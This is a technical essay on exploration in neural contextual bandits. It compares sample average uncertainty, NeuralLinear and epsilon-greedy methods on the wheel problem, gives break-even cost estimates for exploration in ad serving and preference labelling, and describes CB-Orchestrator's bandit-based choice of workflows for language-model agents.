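The sum covers the rounds in which the system chose action $a$, and $\hat r_i$ is the prediction it made before seeing the reward. To choose an action, the system draws a value for each candidate from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, with variance $\tau_a^2/n_a$, and picks the candidate with the highest value. A UCB version adds $\sqrt{\tau_a^2\log t/n_a}$ to each prediction instead of sampling.

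The standard deviation is about 0.015 for the old ad, with 600 clicks from 1,000 impressions, and about 0.22 for the new one, with two from five. The exact posterior gave 0.015 and 0.175. Zhu and Rigotti prove that the two measures agree for large samples when there is no context and rewards are 0 or 1.

A decision takes $K$ forward passes and $K$ random numbers. On the mushroom data, Zhu and Rigotti report that a whole run, including training, took 116 seconds, compared with 113 for an epsilon-greedy network and 791 for NeuralLinear. NeuralLinear's regret was also 32 percent higher on average over seven datasets.

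The comparison between sample average uncertainty and epsilon-greedy is less convincing. On the shuttle data, sample average uncertainty had 0.6 percent of a random policy's regret, while the epsilon-greedy network it was compared with had 40 percent. But the epsilon-greedy network that Riquelme and colleagues tested had between 1 and 2 percent, depending on its settings, so the advantage of sample average uncertainty over a well-tuned epsilon-greedy network may be small.

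The measure also doesn't depend on the current context, so it wouldn't reflect the uncertainty about how an ad will perform at night if it has never run then. Zhu and Rigotti suggest making the measure depend on the context but note that this would make the algorithm substantially more complex.

### The wheel problem

Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel problem so that an algorithm that explores too little earns low reward. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except near the rim, where one of them gives about 50. The quarter of the disc that contains the point determines which one. If the rim begins at radius 0.95, it contains $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75$ percent of the contexts.

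The experiments began with three trials of each action. Each of the four risky actions pays 50 in only 2.4 percent of contexts, so there is a 74 percent chance that none of their twelve trials finds the high reward. If none does, the model predicts 1.2 for the first action and 1.0 for the others, and a greedy policy keeps choosing the first. It then loses 48.8 every time a context falls in the rim. A policy that chooses at random does better, because it picks the right action in a fifth of those contexts.

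Even a lucky trial reveals the high reward in only one quarter of the rim. The chance that the initial trials find it in all four quarters is about 1 in 39,000. An epsilon-greedy policy that explores 5 percent of the time would need about 4,100 rounds on average to find the high reward in a given quarter.

The table shows regret as a percentage of a random policy's regret. The last row follows from the rewards, and the other rows come from Riquelme and colleagues.

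| Radius where the rim begins | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts in the rim | 75% | 51% | 19% | 9.75% | 2% |
| NeuralLinear | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 52.6 |
| Greedy network | 25.1 | 44.9 | 89.9 | 104.7 | 104.2 |
| Bootstrapped networks | 5.9 | 28.5 | 90.6 | 102.6 | 101.8 |
| Always the first action | 124 | 124 | 122 | 120 | 104 |

The contexts here vary widely, but that doesn't help when one action looks best in all of them. Bootstrapped networks failed too, even though they represent uncertainty through training. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly agreed with one another because high rewards were so rare.

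The sampling version of sample average uncertainty had mixed results in Zhu and Rigotti's tests, with 14 percent of a random policy's regret at radius 0.7, 63 percent at 0.95 and 107 percent at 0.99. NeuralLinear's regret at 0.95 was 65 percent of a random policy's in their tests, much worse than in the original ones, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

The wheel bandit is an extreme case, with a hidden reward about 40 times the safe one. On many of the real datasets, Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of ordinary training provided enough exploration. A company whose ads occasionally lead to a very valuable sale has more reason to worry about missing a large, rare reward than one that counts clicks.

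### A break-even estimate

Whether to pay for exploration depends on what it earns. Let $g$ be the value of the extra reward per decision, $c$ the price of the extra computation, $\ell$ the value lost through delay, and $F$ the extra training cost over $T$ decisions. A method pays for itself if

$$T(g - c - \ell) > F.$$

The hard part is estimating $g$, which may be zero if contexts are varied and large if the problem resembles the wheel. But the other terms determine how large $g$ has to be. Running Thompson sampling live also makes a system cumbersome and hard to debug, as Namkoong and colleagues note.

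For advertising, suppose a click is worth ten cents and 2.6 percent of requests lead to a click, so a million requests bring 26,000 clicks. Suppose also that a processor costs five cents an hour and completes ten billion multiply-adds a second. The table uses the advertising network with 42,000 weights and 450 candidates per request. The first row assumes one training pass over each new record.

| Method | Extra cost per million requests (dollars) | Clicks needed to cover it | Added delay on one processor |
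|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, one used per decision | Under 0.001 | Under 1 | None |
| Neural-LinUCB | 0.01 | Under 1 | 0.7 ms |
| UCB from 30 draws of all the weights | 0.77 | 8 | 55 ms |
| NeuralUCB, full matrix | 1,100 | 11,000 | 80 s |

Computation is a minor expense for every method except full-matrix NeuralUCB. Even UCB with 30 draws needs only 0.03 percent more clicks to pay for its computation. Delay can cost much more. If the extra 55 milliseconds made 1 percent of bids late, the company would lose 260 clicks, worth over 30 times what the computation costs. It could avoid most of that delay by splitting the work among 30 processors, which would take about the same total processor time. For a network this small, Pan and colleagues' claim that real systems cannot accept the delay therefore depends partly on how much hardware a company keeps ready.

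Their argument is stronger for larger networks. With 42 million weights, UCB with 30 draws would cost about 770 dollars per million requests and need 29 percent more clicks to break even. Training five networks instead of one would still cost less than a dollar. Training costs so much less because the system scores 450 ads for each request but adds only one record to the training data.

Plentiful feedback can reduce the value of exploration, since an advertising system soon has good estimates for any ad it shows often. But new and rarely shown ads remain uncertain, and the gain from exploring them can still be worthwhile. In the Tencent simulations, GuideBoot got 8 percent more clicks than decaying epsilon-greedy on one site.

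The calculation is different for human preference labels. Suppose a label costs one dollar, and an accelerator that completes 100 trillion multiply-adds a second costs three dollars an hour. Generating and scoring 16 responses instead of two with nine-billion-weight models takes about 135 trillion extra multiply-adds per label. That costs a tenth of a cent at full speed, or about two cents if the hardware runs at 5 percent of its peak. At the lower speed, the extra computation pays for itself if it reduces the number of labels by about 2 percent. Asghari and colleagues' whole system reduced the number by 90 percent. If uncertainty accounted for only a hundredth of that saving, it would still save 1,800 dollars in labels for about 450 dollars of computation.

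Delay hardly matters here because the system prepares the pairs in advance, but the cost of computation still can. Scoring the 16 responses with 100 separate reward models would add about six cents per label at peak speed, but about $1.20 at 5 percent of peak, which is more than the label itself costs. The company would also have to train and store those models.

The result depends on the price of a label. If another language model provides labels at a tenth of a cent each, spending two cents per label on extra computation pays off only if it reduces the number of labels by more than 95 percent. Buying more labels would then usually be cheaper.

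### Exploring in training, then acting greedily

Some systems need to explore only while they are being built. *CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) chooses among workflows for language-model agents. A workflow is a program that combines several calls to a language model, and sometimes other tools, to answer a query. The developer pays for the tokens used in every trial, so the system should learn from few trials.

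The method first builds a pool of workflows, then learns which one suits each query. A fixed embedding model turns the query and the workflow's code into a feature vector, and a small network predicts the chance of a correct answer. During training, the system adds a LinUCB bonus to that prediction. The features never change, so the bonus avoids Neural-LinUCB's problem with retraining.

Training lasts 500 rounds on one benchmark and 1,200 on the others. During training, a bonus favours workflows with little data. Afterwards, the system drops the bonus and picks the workflow with the highest prediction, excluding any with too few trials.

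CB-Orchestrator averaged 81.4 percent across four mathematics and programming benchmarks, 1.6 points above the next best system. On one set of mathematics problems, it used at least 40 percent fewer training tokens than strong recent alternatives, or 30 percent fewer counting the tokens spent building the pool. Reusing workflows probably accounts for part of the saving, so these figures do not isolate the value of the exploration bonus.

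This arrangement requires no uncertainty computation at decision time, but it relies on the queries and the workflows' success rates staying the same. Suppose workflow A solves 80 percent of queries and workflow B solves 70 percent, and an update to the underlying language model then raises B to 90 percent. A frozen greedy policy keeps using A. A greedy policy that continues to learn also keeps using A, because it never tries B, so its estimates would reflect a decline in A but not the improvement in B.

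Sun, Shang and colleagues offer an optional online mode that adapts the model when conditions change and adds workflows for queries that the pool doesn't cover. This mode needs feedback on whether answers were right, which live users may not provide. Where feedback is available, a system could send one query in a hundred to B. While B remained worse, this would lower the average success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. After an update like this one, the system would need about 10,000 queries to collect the 100 trials required to detect that B had become the better choice.
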